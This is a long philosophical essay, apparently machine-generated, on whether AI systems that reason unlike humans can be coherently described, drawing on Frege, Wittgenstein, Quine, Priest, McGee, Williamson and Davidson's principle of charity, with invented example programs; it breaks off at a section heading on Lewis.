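# Whether AI systems that reason unlike humans can be coherently described

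## What would it mean for a machine to reason differently from us?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw conclusions from what their users tell them, for example when they check proofs, trace faults in software or answer questions about contracts. Logic, the philosophy of mind and computer science all bear on whether anyone could coherently describe a system that draws conclusions in a way unlike ours. The question is partly descriptive (would such a system count as a reasoner at all?) and partly evaluative (could its reasoning be good or bad, and by whose standards?). Both parts depend on what "unlike ours" means, and the phrase covers several situations that raise quite different problems.

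### What follows from what

An inference is a step from claims a reasoner already accepts, the premises, to a claim they should support, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example: if a university charges high fees, only rich students will enrol; it does charge high fees; so only rich students will enrol. This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. It may still have a false premise, since scholarships might bring in poorer students whatever the fees are. The argument's validity depends only on its form, so any argument that infers B from "if A then B" and A is also valid. Logicians call this inference rule modus ponens.

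Three other forms of inference resemble modus ponens. Modus tollens, which means inferring not-A from "if A then B" and not-B, is also valid. The other two are fallacies. Affirming the consequent means inferring A from "if A then B" and B. If it rained, the street is wet, but a street may also be wet because a pipe burst. Denying the antecedent means inferring not-B from "if A then B" and not-A.

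Plenty of sensible reasoning is not deductively valid and is not meant to be. Someone who has only ever seen white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, though it could turn out black. A machine that reasons this way breaks no rule of deduction unless it treats the evidence as conclusive.

Validity is a relation between claims, whereas reasoning is something a thinker does over time. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people confuse the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* builds its discussion around his challenge. Suppose a woman believes that if the trains are running, her brother will be home by noon, and she believes that the trains are running. At one o'clock he isn't there. Modus ponens is still valid, but she would be foolish to conclude that he is home. She should give up one of her premises, but logic doesn't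 determine which.

A deductive norm is meant to bridge this gap by specifying how a reasoner's beliefs should respect valid argument. The encyclopedia entry starts with two simple candidates. The first is that a reasoner ought to believe whatever its beliefs logically imply. The second is that it ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs, such as believing both a claim and its negation. Neither works in this simple form. The implication norm would require a person who believes that her socks are blue to also believe that her socks are blue or pigs can fly, along with endless other consequences. It would also require belief in a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. The preface paradox challenges the consistency norm. A careful author believes every claim in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake, because books usually do. Her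 beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to see which one she should drop.

The objections about the socks and the enormous proof rely on the limits of human memory and time. A machine might have far more of both. On this reasoning, it could be obliged to believe things that no human is obliged to believe, and it would then reach different conclusions from ours without violating any standard we accept.

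### People break the norms too

*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, drawing on work by Evans and colleagues, reports that around 100% of people make the modus ponens inference, 60% modus tollens, 75% affirming the consequent and 55% denying the antecedent. More people therefore accept affirming the consequent, a well-known fallacy, than modus tollens, which is valid. The subject matter also makes a difference. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, begin with an argument that people regularly accept: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The fault is plain when "roses" is replaced with "humans".

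The best-known demonstration is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, which Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must say which ones they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five got it right, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Some participants kept defending their choice even after turning over the 7 and finding an A on the back. People do far better when the task uses stamped letters and a postal rule instead.

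So "unlike humans" can mean unlike what people do or unlike the norms people acknowledge. A program that handled all four forms perfectly would be very unlike most people, but no philosopher would find it puzzling. The puzzle concerns systems that depart from the norms, and even those departures may just be mistakes of the kind people make rather than an alien way of reasoning.

### The machines in question

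Most of today's AI systems are built on neural networks. The glossary in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a neural network as a function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them, called weights. An input, converted to numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the values it receives according to its weights and passes on the result. The values computed along the way are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

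Training sets the network's weights. A training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers may also reward some outputs and penalise others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that, unlike ordinary software, such models get their abilities from data rather than from handwritten instructions. Engineers therefore don't have to decide whether the network will follow modus ponens.

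A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Chat systems are language models further trained to follow instructions. Many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it meets a grinder and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answers immediately gives "sugar cube", while one that first writes a chain of thought goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Levine notes that newer models can increasingly do such work without a chain of thought.

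Someone describing how an AI system reasons can draw on its answers, often some written reasoning, and, with access to the network, its weights and activations. None of these sources can replace the others, because a system can resemble us in one respect and differ in another.

### Different verdicts

Harbour is a hypothetical program that directs containers around a port. An operator tells it that if a container is refrigerated, it goes to Bay 3, and that container 12 is refrigerated. When the operator asks where container 12 goes, Harbour replies that the information is not enough to determine the answer. It gives the same reply when asked again. For container 11, which is also refrigerated, Harbour immediately answers "Bay 3".

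This is a verdict difference, meaning that the system accepts or rejects different conclusions than we would from the same premises. The difference could have several ordinary explanations. Harbour may have a fault. It may have information that Bay 3 cannot take heavy containers, in which case it has rejected the operator's first premise and its inference is normal. Or "if" in Harbour's language may mean what "usually, if" means in ours. An observer has to rule out these explanations before claiming that Harbour reasons differently, because each would account for the verdict without any difference in reasoning.

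The remaining option is to look for a pattern in Harbour's answers. Suppose Harbour applies modus ponens to containers under twenty tonnes and to nothing heavier, whatever the question is about, and no belief about weight explains this. Observers could then describe something definite, though it would be unclear whether it was a strange way of reasoning or an ordinary one with a defect. If they found no pattern, they could list Harbour's answers but not describe its reasoning.

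### Different rules

Ledger, another invented system, checks mathematical arguments. A student submits a proof that some number has a certain property. She assumes that no number has it, derives a contradiction and concludes that some number must. Ledger accepts that the assumption is false but rejects the last step, explaining that it will accept "some number has this property" only when somebody produces such a number or a method for finding one. When the student points out that Ledger made the same step in a proof of its own the day before, Ledger withdraws that proof.

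This is a rule difference, a difference in the standards that a system endorses. The student's step is allowed in classical logic, the standard modern logic, in which every claim is either true or false and a contradiction implies everything. Ledger's rules belong to intuitionistic logic, which ties truth in mathematics to proof. It is a non-classical logic, meaning one that rejects some principle of classical logic. Mathematicians have written out its rules exactly, so Ledger is easy to describe, at least for anyone who knows them. The rules also fit together into something a thinker could live by, which is the main thing a describer has to check here. Philosophers have long disputed whether the same could be true of a logical alien, an imagined thinker whose basic laws of thought contradict ours.

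Ledger's withdrawn proof matters because a reasoner can endorse a rule without always obeying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the normative status of logic illustrates this with chess. A player who makes an illegal move is still playing chess if she acknowledges that the rules bind her, for instance by taking the move back when somebody objects. On the corresponding view of thought, someone who makes logical blunders is still a thinker if they can recognise them as blunders, perhaps after some prompting. We can therefore roughly distinguish a slip from a different rule by whether the reasoner takes the step back or defends it.

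The test is only rough, as Wason's participants show. They defended a wrong answer with the refuting card in front of them, but few would conclude that they had a different logic, since people have so little trouble with the same task when it uses stamps and letters. Stubbornness about one problem is therefore not enough evidence to attribute a rule to a reasoner. The reasoner has to apply the rule across subjects, and to its own work as well as to other people's.

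### Different processes

The third invented system, Atlas, answers questions about classes of things. A user tells it that all herons are birds and that all birds lay eggs, and asks whether all herons lay eggs. Atlas answers yes. Testers give it a thousand such problems, none with more than three classes, and every answer matches the logic textbook. An engineer then inspects Atlas and finds that it represents each class as a circle on a flat surface, moves the circles until they fit the premises, and reads off the answer. It contains no rule about "all" or "some".

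When two reasoners differ only in process, they reach the same verdicts by different routes. Our own logic is then enough to describe Atlas's answers. But the textbook description leaves out how Atlas reaches them, and that difference can eventually lead to a different verdict. For example, a user might mention four classes and say that each of the sixteen possible combinations of membership has at least one member. This is consistent, but four circles divide a flat surface into at most fourteen regions, so Atlas finds no arrangement of circles that fits and reports a contradiction.

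The same problem arises with real networks. Levine points out that two networks can fit the same training data by different internal mechanisms and disagree on new kinds of input. Testing them on more examples like those in the training data will not distinguish them.

Psychologists do not agree on how humans reason, which makes it hard to say when a machine reasons differently. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* lists rival accounts of how people understand "if A then B": they apply rules of inference, estimate how probable B is given A, or picture the possibilities that the sentence allows. Even a shared mistake has competing explanations. People who affirm the consequent may be matching words in the premises with words in the conclusion, Kosourikhina and Handley write. They may also have pictured one possibility and overlooked the others, or simply judged the conclusion likely.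 Two people who give the same wrong answer could therefore reason as differently from each other as either does from a machine.

### What a coherent description requires

A coherent description of any of these systems must be consistent, but the system itself need not be. The author in the preface paradox has inconsistent beliefs, yet we can report them without contradicting ourselves. "She believes that p, and she believes that not-p" may be true, whereas "She believes that p, and she does not believe that p" cannot be. An inconsistent reasoner is therefore not ruled out from the start, although someone who finds inconsistency everywhere in a system may begin to doubt that "belief" is the right word.

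The description also has to predict new behaviour. Levine retells a standard case in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "it goes for the coin" and "it moves right" fitted the program's behaviour equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still moved right. A summary of its past behaviour would not have helped predict this, and the natural description, "it goes for the coin", was wrong.

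A sceptic's strongest objection is to this requirement. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that no one, not just today's engineers, can construct a theory of how a network's billions of weights lead to its outputs, because any such theory would depend on the values of all those weights. This counts against deriving each output from the weights in a form that a person could follow, but not against a shorter description at another level. A chess player can often guess her opponent's next move without a theory of his neurons. The sceptic would need to show that no compact description of any kind predicts what a network will do in new cases, and the number of weights does not establish that.

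Finally, the description has to specify what would count as a mistake by the system. If the game-playing program was trying to get the coin, running past it was a mistake. If it was only ever trying to move right, it did what it had learned to do, and the mistake was its designers'. If nothing the system did could count as a mistake under a description, that description would record the system's behaviour without treating it as reasoning.

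Two observers can predict exactly the same answers from Harbour about containers and still disagree about which answers are mistakes. One says that Harbour's rule is modus ponens for light containers only, so its reply about container 12 is correct by its own standard. The other says that its rule is modus ponens and that a defect blocks it when containers are heavy, so the same reply is a mistake. Both accounts are consistent, and more answers about containers will never decide between them. It would help to know whether Harbour corrects itself when an operator points out the discrepancy, or what its internal computations do when the weight passes twenty tonnes. Even with that evidence, a sceptic could still ask what makes Harbour's replies inferences and not merely the effects of causes.

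## Could anything think while rejecting basic laws of logic?

Harbour, the imaginary port program, departed from modus ponens only for heavy containers. In the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined a far larger departure, in which we might meet beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours outright, so that they often reached opposite results. He said that this would be "a hitherto unknown type of madness". Philosophers still disagree about whether Frege meant that these beings, the original logical aliens, would think badly or would not be thinking at all.

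### Frege's case against psychologism

Frege attacked psychologism, the view that logic describes how human minds work. On this view, the law that every object is identical with itself (the law of identity) is a report that people cannot regard an object as different from itself. Frege objected that such a report is about human beings at a particular time (his example was 1893), whereas the law is about neither people nor times. A claim can also be true even if everyone believes it is false.

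If psychologism were right, the aliens' laws of logic would hold for them and ours would hold for us. Frege thought that a psychologistic logician could not ask who is right, because answering would take a standard that is more than a fact about either population's habits. In *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, Conant (1991) turns this point against psychologism itself. When its supporters call their theory true, they can only mean that creatures like them cannot help believing it, and the aliens may not be compelled to believe it.

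All this supports the claim that an inference is valid or invalid whoever makes it, but it does not show that the aliens fail to think. Someone could accept it and still hold that the aliens think but get nearly everything wrong.

### Bad thinkers or no thinkers

Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think "if one is to think at all". The two halves of that remark are in tension, because a rule can guide only someone who is able to break it. If obeying logical laws is part of what thinking is, nobody can think illogically, so there is no point in saying that anyone ought to think logically. If the laws only prescribe how to think, a creature that ignores them is still thinking, just as a driver who runs a red light is still driving.

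Conant and David Cerbone emphasise that logic makes thinking what it is. Read strictly, this means that an activity counts as thinking only if every part of it applies the laws of logic correctly. Even the smallest deviation would then disqualify it, and the three quarters of people who affirm the consequent would not be thinking when they do so. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, describes a way to soften the doctrine that is available to similar readings of Kant. The understanding never violates logical laws by itself, and mistakes happen when something else interferes with it, such as a lapse of attention. This saves the doctrine, but some of Wason's participants kept defending their wrong answers, and it is odd to say that their thinking was interrupted the whole time.

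Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker instead hold that Frege never made logic part of the definition of thinking, so beings who reject basic logical laws are still thinkers, though very bad ones. Some of Frege's text supports this reading. He says we can suppose that there are beings who reject the law of identity, but not that they are right to do so. He also often uses "thinking" to mean merely grasping a thought, and people have to grasp a contradiction to see what is wrong with it. But Frege is mainly concerned with judgement, the step from grasping a thought to recognising it as true. Judgement aims at truth, and valid inference never leads from truths to a falsehood. If a creature systematically rejected valid inference, it is hard to see what would make its activity an attempt to reach the truth.

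A third reading places the condition on the agent. To judge, a creature must be sensitive to the basic laws of logic and acknowledge that they bind it, though it may break them. The earlier example of the chess player who takes back an illegal move illustrates this idea. A logical alien would find nothing to correct when shown that it had contradicted itself. It might still grasp a thought and its negation, but it would not be judging either to be true.

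Frege says that anyone who judges must acknowledge the law of identity or else fall into confusion and finally give up judging, but he adds at once that he neither disputes nor endorses this opinion. Defenders of the agent-relative reading take the disclaimer to cover only the remark just before it, that our nature and circumstances force us to make judgements. It could also cover everything before it, so the passage does not settle what Frege believed. The agent-relative view is still the most plausible of the three, since it leaves room for error and explains what the aliens lack. Its weak point is the word "acknowledge". A person might study a law for years and then reject a small class of its applications for reasons she can state, and the view does not specify whether she still acknowledges the law.

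There is a short argument that everyone must acknowledge at least the law of non-contradiction, the principle that no claim is true together with its negation. Someone who denies the law presumably means her denial to rule out its opposite, so she relies on the law in denying it. This argument works against an alien who holds that every claim is compatible with its negation, but not against someone who holds that only a few unusual claims are, because she can add that her denial is not one of them.

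### Conant's argument that there is nothing to rule out

Conant traces the logical alien back to a theological dispute. Descartes held that God could have made contradictories true together, although human minds cannot comprehend how. He compared our knowledge of this to touching a mountain too big to put our arms around. Thomas Aquinas, four centuries earlier, had preferred to say that such things cannot be done, rather than that God cannot do them. Conant thinks both men talk as though there were something beyond logic and the only question were whether anyone could reach it. Psychologistic logicians make the same assumption when they describe their aliens.

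Conant compares Frege's discussion to an onion, with each layer giving way to another. If we say that the aliens disagree with us, they must be asserting something that cannot be true if what we assert is true. This is logical incompatibility, and to find it between their claims and ours we have to apply the logic that they were supposed to lack. If we say instead that they merely make different sounds from ours, then, Conant writes, they disagree with us no more than the moos of two cows disagree with each other, and we have not described an example of alien thought.

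Conant thinks we cannot even conclude that logical aliens are impossible. To judge that something is impossible, we first have to grasp what it would be. If thought is logical by its nature, the phrase "illogical thought" gives us nothing to grasp, so "illogical thought is impossible" is as empty as "illogical thought is possible". He finds this position in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. On his reading, a sentence is nonsense only because we have failed to give some of its words a meaning, never because it has a meaning that logic forbids. If so, we only had the impression of considering a possibility, and we did not discover a limit that thought cannot cross.

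In *The Logical Alien*, a review of the volume of replies, Spinelli points out that this last step assumes that grasping a thought means grasping what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. Spinelli contrasts this assumption with the view of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who distinguished meaningless strings of words, such as "but or home", from absurd ones, such as "round square". Nobody can see or imagine a round square, but people can wonder whether there are any and explain why there cannot be, so their thoughts about round squares seem to have content. Mathematicians constantly rely on this when they suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, and derive a contradiction from it.

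A defender of Conant can reply that these mathematicians hold logic fixed while they suppose something about numbers, whereas supposing a wholly different logic leaves nothing to determine what would follow. This reply works only because the supposition removes all of logic at once. Someone who supposes that a single principle fails can work out the consequences using the others. Likewise, the dilemma about disagreement requires that we and the aliens share enough logic for some of their claims to conflict with some of ours, not that we agree on any particular law. Spinelli points out that intuitionists and classical logicians, who disagree over whether every claim is either true or false, do not seriously accuse each other of failing to think logically.

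Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, disputes Conant's historical account of how Frege understood the necessity of logic, but the dilemma does not depend on whose idea it was. In another review of *The Logical Alien*, the psychologist Wannberg makes the more serious complaint that the book, despite its length, never tests its claims on real cases, such as scientific revolutions, clashes between cultures or the speech of delusional patients.

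### Wittgenstein's wood sellers

Wittgenstein returned to Frege's aliens in his later work and gave them a specific practice. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he describes people who pile timber in heaps of various heights and price each heap by the area of ground it covers. They justify this by saying that whoever buys more wood must pay more. A visitor might try to correct them by spreading the logs of a heap they consider small over a wider area. They might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein remarks that we should presumably say they do not mean the same by "a lot of wood" as we do, and that they have a quite different system of payment.

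Barry Stroud argued in "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965) that the wood sellers, who unlike Frege's aliens seem easy to understand at first, become harder to understand as we fill in the details. They would have to believe that a plank becomes more wood when someone turns it from its narrow edge onto its broad side. A man might lift as much wood as he could, drop it, and find from the way it scattered that he had lifted more than he could lift. It is also unclear whether they think they shrink when they stand on one leg. With each answer we have to give up more of the knowledge of size, weight and effort that we relied on to understand them in the first place.

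Stroud thought it a contingent fact that people count and measure as they do, and that we can acknowledge this without being able to describe an alternative in any detail. His argument is therefore about what we can describe, and it does not prove that nothing could live as the wood sellers do.

If the wood sellers reason oddly only about timber, there are several ordinary explanations. They may be charging for the use of the ground, following a custom whose reason everybody has forgotten, or using "more wood" to mean "wood covering more ground". They are harder to understand if they have no such explanation and apply the same idea to planks, loads and their own bodies. Even then, they are reasoning strangely about quantity, and nothing in the story suggests that they reject modus ponens.

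### Quine on changing the subject

W. V. Quine turned Wittgenstein's remark about meaning into a general argument about translation. Travellers had reported that some peoples had a "pre-logical mentality" that was comfortable with contradictions, but Quine thought mistranslation was more likely. Pearson (2011) explains his reason in *Logic and Intelligibility*. A translation that has people affirming plain contradictions makes them affirm something obviously false, and is no more credible than one on which they regularly call red things "blue". Unlike Frege, Quine did not treat logic as a precondition of thinking. His idea is one source of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the interpreted system largely right and consistent.

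In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine applied the idea to logicians. Suppose someone announces a new logic in which "and" obeys all the laws we associate with "or", and vice versa. We would conclude that he had only swapped the two words. Quine then considered a logician who accepts some claims of the form "p and not-p" and denies that they imply everything. This logician may believe he is talking about negation, Quine said, but his sign is no longer recognisable as negation, so he has changed the subject rather than denied a law of logic.

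Unlike Conant's argument, this one addresses local deviation, since it applies even to someone who rejects only a single law. But it does not show that local deviation is impossible. Quine himself thought that scientists might one day have good reason to revise logic, and he granted that a logician who changes the subject is not necessarily wrong to do so. He concluded that we should describe the dissenter as using a different connective rather than as denying what we assert. Someone trying to describe an unfamiliar reasoner could work with that result.

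The argument is also less secure when the deviation is small. An interpreter can retranslate the swapped words so that all of the speaker's remarks make sense. But if a speaker uses "not" as everyone else does except in a few puzzling cases, no other English word fits her usage better, and an interpreter has little reason to conclude that she means something else. Some laws of logic are also less obvious than others. It would be astonishing to find people who accept that it is raining and not raining whenever they look out of the window, but much less so to find someone who doubts that a contradiction implies everything, a principle that seems like a trick to many students when they first meet it.

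### A philosopher who accepts contradictions

Graham Priest is a real example of the logician Quine had in mind. He accepts some contradictions, and his best-known reason is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it describes itself correctly, so it is not true. If it is not true, it again describes itself correctly, so it is true. Many logicians have tried to block this reasoning by restricting what sentences can express or by allowing that some are neither true nor false. Priest accepts the result in *In Contradiction* (1987), where he holds that the liar sentence is both true and false.

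In classical logic, every claim would follow from that admission. Priest uses a logic in which a claim can be true only, false only, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) in every case in which all its premises are. Let A be the liar sentence and B the claim that Paris is in Spain. A is both true and false, so A and not-A are each at least true. B is false only. The inference from A and not-A to B is therefore invalid, so accepting the contradiction doesn't commit a reasoner to every claim. These rules are exact enough to program into a machine.

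A drawback of Priest's logic is that the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to B, which people use whenever they eliminate possibilities, can fail when A is both true and false. Priest recommends using it anyway where there is no reason to suspect a contradiction, so his everyday reasoning resembles everyone else's. On the agent-relative reading of Frege, he still seems not to count as judging, because he has considered the law of non-contradiction and declined to be bound by it. Yet he gives reasons, answers objections and corrects mistakes in his proofs. It is more sensible to conclude that a thinker need not acknowledge unrestricted non-contradiction than that Priest has stopped judging.

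Priest also avoids Conant's dilemma, because he distinguishes rejecting a claim from accepting its negation. He accepts both the liar sentence and its negation, but he holds that nobody can accept and reject the same claim at the same time. So when he rejects the claim that a contradiction implies everything, his opponents know what he is ruling out. A follower of Frege can take some comfort in this, because Priest keeps a prohibition very like the law of non-contradiction, as a limit on a thinker's attitudes.

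Priest also has an answer to Quine. The charge that Priest has changed the meaning of "not" assumes that the classical rules capture what the word meant all along, which is the point in dispute. If the ordinary English "not" allows the liar sentence to be both true and false, then classical logicians are the ones who changed its meaning.

### McGee's election

Modus ponens looks harder to give up than the principle that a contradiction implies everything. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that it fails in English. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, opinion polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

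- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- The winner will be a Republican.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter would almost certainly win if Reagan didn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that Reagan has a 70% chance of winning, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. The first premise is certain, because Anderson is the only Republican left once Reagan is out. The second has a probability of 75%. Assessing the conclusion means setting aside the cases in which Reagan wins. Anderson has 5 of the remaining 30 points, so his chance of winning if Reagan doesn't is about 17%.

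McGee noticed that all his examples have a conditional inside a conditional, and he traced the problem to a principle called exportation, which lets us move from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B then C". English speakers seem to accept this move freely. He proved that exportation and modus ponens are hard to combine. The proof uses the material conditional, written A ⊃ B, which logicians count as true whenever A is false or B is true. B follows logically from A ⊃ B and A together. An English conditional ought to hold whenever its second part follows logically from its first, so "if (A ⊃ B) and A, then B" holds. Exportation turns this into "if A ⊃ B, then if A then B". Given A ⊃ B, modus ponens then yields "if A then B".

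An English conditional would therefore be true whenever the material conditional was. Modus ponens also guarantees the reverse, so the two would always have the same truth value. McGee thinks this is plainly wrong about English, because it would make "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" true merely because Reagan is going to win. To avoid this result, he gives up modus ponens for conditionals that contain other conditionals, though he sees every reason to think it has no exceptions for simple ones.

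Four decades later, McGee's critics still disagree about what went wrong. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argue that the inference is valid and that pragmatic factors, which concern how people use and interpret such sentences, distort our reaction to the argument. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* offers another diagnosis. Someone may reasonably believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose, because it very likely will, and also believe that some ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, as with the author's beliefs in the preface paradox. The election, slightly modified, has the same structure. If high probability is enough for belief, then a person's rational beliefs may imply something she should not believe. On this diagnosis, the example counts against the deductive norm that people should believe whatever their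 beliefs imply, and modus ponens can still preserve truth.

McGee anticipated this kind of defence. He imagines a future linguist who has proved that modus ponens always preserves truth in English, and who sees a large creature in a distant net. It is probably a fish, and if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. The linguist can now prove that the sentence "If the creature has lungs, it is a lungfish" is true. But she does not believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and an animal with lungs would more likely be a porpoise. She has to accept that the conditional is true while declining to believe it. This is awkward, but someone who already accepts the lottery example might tolerate it.

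Whether McGee or his critics are right hardly matters to the question of alien thought. McGee examined some instances of a basic rule, rejected them on reflection and explained why. His critics understood him well enough to write replies for forty years, and they did not need to question whether he was thinking.

### Williamson on understanding and inference

In "Understanding and Inference" (2003), Timothy Williamson uses cases like this to build a general argument against the view that anyone who understands a logical word must be disposed to make certain inferences with it. On that view, someone who is not inclined to accept modus ponens does not understand "if". If that were right, Quine's charge would automatically apply to every dissenter.

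Williamson's best-known examples, from *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), concern the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". One of his characters believes that a sentence of the form "every F is a G" requires there to be at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes have never existed, so he thinks the sentence is false. Another believes that claims using vague words can be neither true nor false. Since evolution must have produced some borderline vixens, he declines to call the sentence true. Both are native speakers of English who learned the words in the usual way and talk to their neighbours without difficulty. They differ from other speakers in holding a bad theory. Williamson argues that a competent speaker could likewise reject any inference, however basic, for theoretical reasons.

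Defenders of the view Williamson attacks can say that these speakers still feel inclined to make the normal inference but have learned to override that inclination. This is plausible for McGee, who keeps what he calls the "entrenched belief" that modus ponens is valid for simple conditionals. Williamson answers that a speaker's theory could become second nature, until the old inclination had gone, and that the speaker's neighbours would have no more trouble understanding him than before. If that is possible, and nothing obvious rules it out, then no single inference is required for understanding.

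The argument applies to each basic inference taken separately, but it does not follow that anyone could reject all of them together. We can make sense of Williamson's characters, and of Priest and McGee, because of everything else they say and infer. A being that rejected every inference we make would lack this background, so Conant's dilemma would apply to it in full, and we could not tell its denials from meaningless noise.

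The real dissenters also differ in which laws they keep. Intuitionists give up the principle that every claim is either true or false, but keep the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Priest keeps the first and rejects the second. McGee disputes neither principle but restricts modus ponens, which intuitionists accept without restriction. Perhaps a thinker has to accept many laws of logic, but there is no single law that every thinker has to accept.

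## How much rationality must an interpreter find in a system?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary and knows nothing of a speaker's culture or beliefs. Her task, called radical interpretation, is to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. If an interpreter can find such attitudes in a system only by assuming that it reasons well, there is a limit to how badly, or how strangely, anything with beliefs can reason.

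### Starting from what people say

Davidson's interpreter can watch speakers and their surroundings. She cannot begin with a list of their beliefs because, as Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), nobody could know their beliefs in detail without already understanding the language. He allows her one fact about their minds, that they hold certain sentences true. She may be able to tell this from their reactions to a sentence before she has any idea what it means.

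Donald Davidson's 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation" uses the example of Kurt, a German speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. After enough such observations, the interpreter guesses that "Es regnet" is true when spoken if and only if it is raining near the speaker. Philosophers call a statement of this form a T-sentence, with T for truth. German has infinitely many sentences, so nobody could write a T-sentence for each one, and the interpreter needs a finite theory that implies them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives an example with one clause for "Schnee", which means snow, and another for "ist weiss", which applies to white things. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

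An interpreter's theory can get one sentence right for a silly reason. For example, it is correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. But a theory that implies this has to connect "Schnee" with grass or make some equally odd assignment, and it will go wrong when somebody points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee!" The interpreter therefore has to test her theory as a whole.

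Davidson recommended that the interpreter begin by fitting her own logic onto the language. She looks for sentences that speakers accept whatever happens and for patterns in their inferences, and uses these to identify the words for "not", "and" and "every". She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which speakers accept at some times and not at others. If Kurt were one of Frege's logical aliens, she could not complete the first step.

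### Why charity looks unavoidable

Kurt holds "Es regnet" true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. The interpreter sees only that he holds it true. If he held it true on a dry day, he might be wrong about the weather, or the sentence might mean something else. She could attribute almost any belief to him by adjusting her account of what his words mean.

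Davidson used the principle of charity to hold steady one of the two unknowns, Kurt's beliefs. The interpreter assumes that these beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards, then works out what his sentences mean. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes Davidson's remark that charity "is not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". Davidson also used charity to argue that every language must be at least partly translatable into ours.

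Perhaps an interpreter who refuses to be charitable will get nowhere, but this is only a point about method. A speaker might still have many false and contradictory beliefs that nobody can discover. To rule that out, Davidson needs a claim about what beliefs are. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that Davidson later separated two strands of the principle of charity. Correspondence requires that a speaker's beliefs largely fit the world around him, and coherence requires that he be largely rational.

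Ludwig supports coherence with the example of someone who believes there is a gun in a desk drawer. She must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, and much else. If she denied all of this, we would have no reason to think her belief was about a gun. Actions need a similar background. We can say that a driver stepped on the brakes to stop the car only if he thought braking would stop it. On Davidson's view, irrationality is a "perturbation of reason", which an observer can identify only because most of what surrounds it makes sense.

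This explains why experiments like Wason's do not show that people lack beliefs. A psychologist who says that a participant failed the selection task has already assumed that the participant understood the instructions, wanted to follow them and believed that the cards had two sides. Ludwig adds that the requirement has no sharp boundary. As we imagine someone becoming more incoherent, we become less sure that we are imagining an agent, but no single mistake makes her stop being one.

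Coherence in this sense is a much looser requirement than obedience to every law of logic. McGee and Priest can meet it, and so can Harbour, which applies modus ponens only to light containers. The requirement is also vague. Beliefs have endless trivial consequences, so nobody can count them and check that most of them cohere, and an interpreter has to judge which failures matter.

### The man with the martini

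Richard Grandy objected in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973) that the most charitable interpretation is sometimes plainly wrong. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person who has a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who tries to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible will take his belief to be about the man in the garden, but Paul is far more likely to be mistaken about the man he can see.

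Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative to the principle of charity. On his principle, an interpreter should attribute a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to our own as possible. Charity favors attributing true beliefs, whereas humanity favors attributing beliefs we can imagine having in the same position, including false ones. For example, if a program learned everything it knows from records that end last year, an interpreter following the principle of humanity would expect it to have outdated beliefs and would not need to find an interpretation that makes its answers correct.

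This is hard to apply to machines because of the phrase "in the same position". We know roughly what we would think if we walked into Paul's party, but we know much less about what we would think if we had read millions of documents and had never seen rain.

### Lewis and the facts about Karl

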